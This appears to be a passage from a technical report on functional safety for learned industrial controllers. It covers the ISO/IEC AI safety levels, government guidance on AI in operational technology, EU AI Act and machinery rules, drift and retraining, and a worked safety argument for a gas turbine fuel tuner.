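Until recently, the standards offered little help with learned software. ISO/IEC notes in its 2024 report that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Engineers usually specify what a program must do and then check the program against that specification. A learned function has no such specification, because the training data determine what it does. ISO/IEC also warns that training on a growing number of ordinary observations can bias a model away from rare but critical conditions.

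The report sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety:

- Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system. It is A1 if the AI can make decisions automatically and A2 if it cannot, as when it only runs diagnostics.
- Level B covers AI used only to develop such a system, with the same division into B1 and B2.
- Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function at all, because engineers have separated it sufficiently and controlled its behaviour.

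ISO/IEC's example for level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which is what a turbine tuner or a column controller does. Running the policy on a separate computer and preventing it from writing to the trip is not enough to justify level D, because the policy still influences how often the trip has to act.

The report divides AI inside a safety function into technology that developers can build and review under existing standards and technology for which they cannot directly show compliance. For the second kind, it proposes a three-stage assessment of how developers create the model, how they validate it and how it runs, with acceptance criteria for each stage. A large neural network trained by reinforcement learning would normally need this assessment. The report also discusses using conventional equipment to monitor AI, through supervision that keeps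 behaviour within set limits and detectors that switch to another controller. The safety filters and backup controllers described earlier are examples.

A technical report only informs engineers, but its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set requirements. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 1 contains the requirements, and the German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes it as a companion to the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 contains worked examples. The comment period on Part 3's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, but a draft at this stage can still change considerably. Until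 the series is published, ISO/IEC has no AI-specific functional safety requirements against which a company could certify a learned controller.

### Advice from governments

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia led the work. The guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure and has no legal force.

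They first advise checking whether an established technology would do the job. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and they urge caution where AI influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that determine when it does so. Testing should begin on dedicated equipment, continue with real hardware connected to a simulated process, and only then move to the plant.

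This doesn't rule out closed-loop control. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to trigger points where a person must step in. That suits a slow process such as the Yokkaichi column, but a wind turbine would need automatic fallback.

The agencies advise owners to update AI models continuously with new plant data to keep them accurate, but this conflicts with functional safety practice. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the function gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The agencies' concern is also legitimate, because a policy that never changes becomes outdated as the plant ages. The practical answer is to collect data continuously but change the policy only in separate versions, with engineers testing each version before it takes over.

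### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on high-risk systems, including safety components in energy and water supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the Act's dates and its definition of a safety component. A safety component is now one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software that only optimises or automates is excluded unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

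A turbine tuner is a borderline case. Its purpose is to optimise, so the exclusion seems to apply, but a bad fuel split can crack a combustor and might injure someone. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, suggests how officials would classify it. A system that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid is not high-risk, because separate equipment handles the core safety functions, and neither is a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk. None of the examples is a closed-loop valve controller backed by an independent trip. If the Commission reasons the same way, the tuner's legal category will depend on whether the plant stays safe whatever the learned policy does.

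The category may also depend on who owns the plant. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk under the infrastructure rule only if its user is a designated "critical entity". The same tuner could then be high-risk at a large power station but outside this rule at a factory that generates its own electricity, although the combustor is equally dangerous in both.

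The duties for infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already in service before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The law does not settle whether retraining a policy on new data is a significant change, so an owner who has to retrain for safety reasons could hesitate because the new version might lose the exemption.

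Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would set out how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one harmonised quality management standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, and the other standards were still in development.

The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an outside body to assess safety components with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A tuner that only trims fuel would not normally be such a component, but a learned overspeed trip might be. The law applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The July 2026 amendment moved the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the machinery rules. The Commission has to write these requirements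 so that they apply by 2 August 2028, and until it does, manufacturers of learned safety functions will not know the exact rules they must meet.

### Retraining, drift and lost skills

Before changing equipment, such as replacing a valve with a different type, plant engineers have long had to review how the change affects the hazards, test it and update the documents. A retrained policy should go through the same process even if the surrounding program is identical, because its commands can differ in any situation. The old version's failure-free hours can still provide some evidence for the new version if engineers run the new one on recorded inputs and examine every case where the commands differ noticeably. But this comparison covers only situations that arose under the old version's control.

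A plant can change while the policy stays the same, a problem called *drift*. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and setting bounds to detect drift. For a learned controller, useful signs include measurements outside the range of the training data, a safety filter that corrects more proposed actions than before, and a plant that spends more time near its limits.

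Trips are too rare to serve as a warning, but alarms set below the trip level can. In the temperature example, an alarm 10 degrees below the trip would sound about 41 times a year at the old setpoint and 113 times a year after the 3-degree increase. Operators could notice the change from three alarms a month to nine within a few weeks, whereas the change from 0.1 to 0.93 trips could take years to confirm. This works only if the alarm and the trip respond to the same gradual process, so it would not warn of a hazard that appears abruptly.

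CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A safety argument that counts on an operator's response has to account for this loss. For example, if operators resolve nine in ten upsets before the trip has to act, and lack of practice reduces that to five in ten, the demand rate on the trip rises fivefold with no change to the policy or the trip. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate vibration sensors or their own senses. Regular manual practice also helps, but it gives up some of the savings that justified the controller.

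Judging whether a learned controller is safe enough requires knowledge from both the supplier, who knows what the training covered and where the policy did badly, and the owner, who knows about the worn valve and next month's change of fuel. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to demand contracts that describe the AI features in detail, let the owner switch them off, and oblige the supplier to report any sign that the AI can act inappropriately. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between a system's provider and the companies that supply its parts. If another company takes over the provider's role, the original provider must normally disclose known limitations and failure modes. Contracts should also settle who may retrain the policy and who repeats the safety review afterwards, because a supplier that updates a policy remotely can invalidate the owner's safety argument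 without the owner noticing.

### A safety argument for one turbine tuner

In a hypothetical example, a learned policy trims the pilot fuel share on a gas turbine. The company decides that the policy may cause serious combustor damage at most 0.0005 times a year. The company's argument that the policy meets this limit could have six steps.

1. The tuner can only make small, slow changes. A separate controller keeps the trim within 1 percentage point of the value in the operators' table and lets it move by at most 0.1 point a minute. Engineers confirm this by sending absurd commands and measuring what reaches the valves.
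2. The hazard analysis has found every way in which this trim can do serious damage. The main ones are humming and loss of the flame. Extra NOx may break the operating permit, but it does not damage the turbine. The evidence is a record of the analysis, made by people who know this combustor and repeated for cold weather and changes of fuel.
3. An independent trip cuts the fuel when pressure oscillations exceed a limit, and its chance of failure is at most 0.005. It has its own sensors, logic, valve and power supply, and technicians test it every year.
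4. The trip acts in time even for the worst trim that the tuner can command. Engineers check this on the turbine itself with the trip set to a lower, harmless level.
5. The tuner causes at most 0.1 demands a year. This is the weakest step.
6. The policy in service is the one that the company assessed. Its weights are frozen, every new version goes through the change procedure, and the turbine returns to the operators' table if the drift monitors exceed their thresholds.

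Steps 1, 3 and 6 concern conventional equipment and procedures, which engineers know how to check. Step 2 depends on the team's knowledge and imagination, as it does for any controller. Step 4 is less certain because a test at a low trip level does not show how fast violent humming develops at full load. The slow trim helps because the combustor should approach the dangerous region gradually.

Step 5 is the weakest because the company has almost no direct evidence for it when the tuner enters service. After a year without a trip, the 95 percent upper bound is still three demands a year. Multiplying by 0.005 gives 0.015 cases of damage a year, which is 30 times the target. Ten identical turbines could accumulate the necessary 30 trip-free years in three calendar years, but humming can vary from one combustor to the next. Alarm counts would provide earlier evidence if humming grew smoothly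 with the fuel split, but a year with few alarms would be weak evidence if humming jumps from quiet to violent.

The company can reduce its dependence on this step. It could assume one demand on the trip a year instead of 0.1 and install a trip with a failure chance of 0.0005. Three trip-free years on this turbine would then support the assumption, but the company would have to start operating without that evidence. Or it could narrow the trim range until no permitted setting caused humming in tests across the turbine's loads and fuels, though it would probably lose some of the NOx reduction it bought the tuner to achieve.
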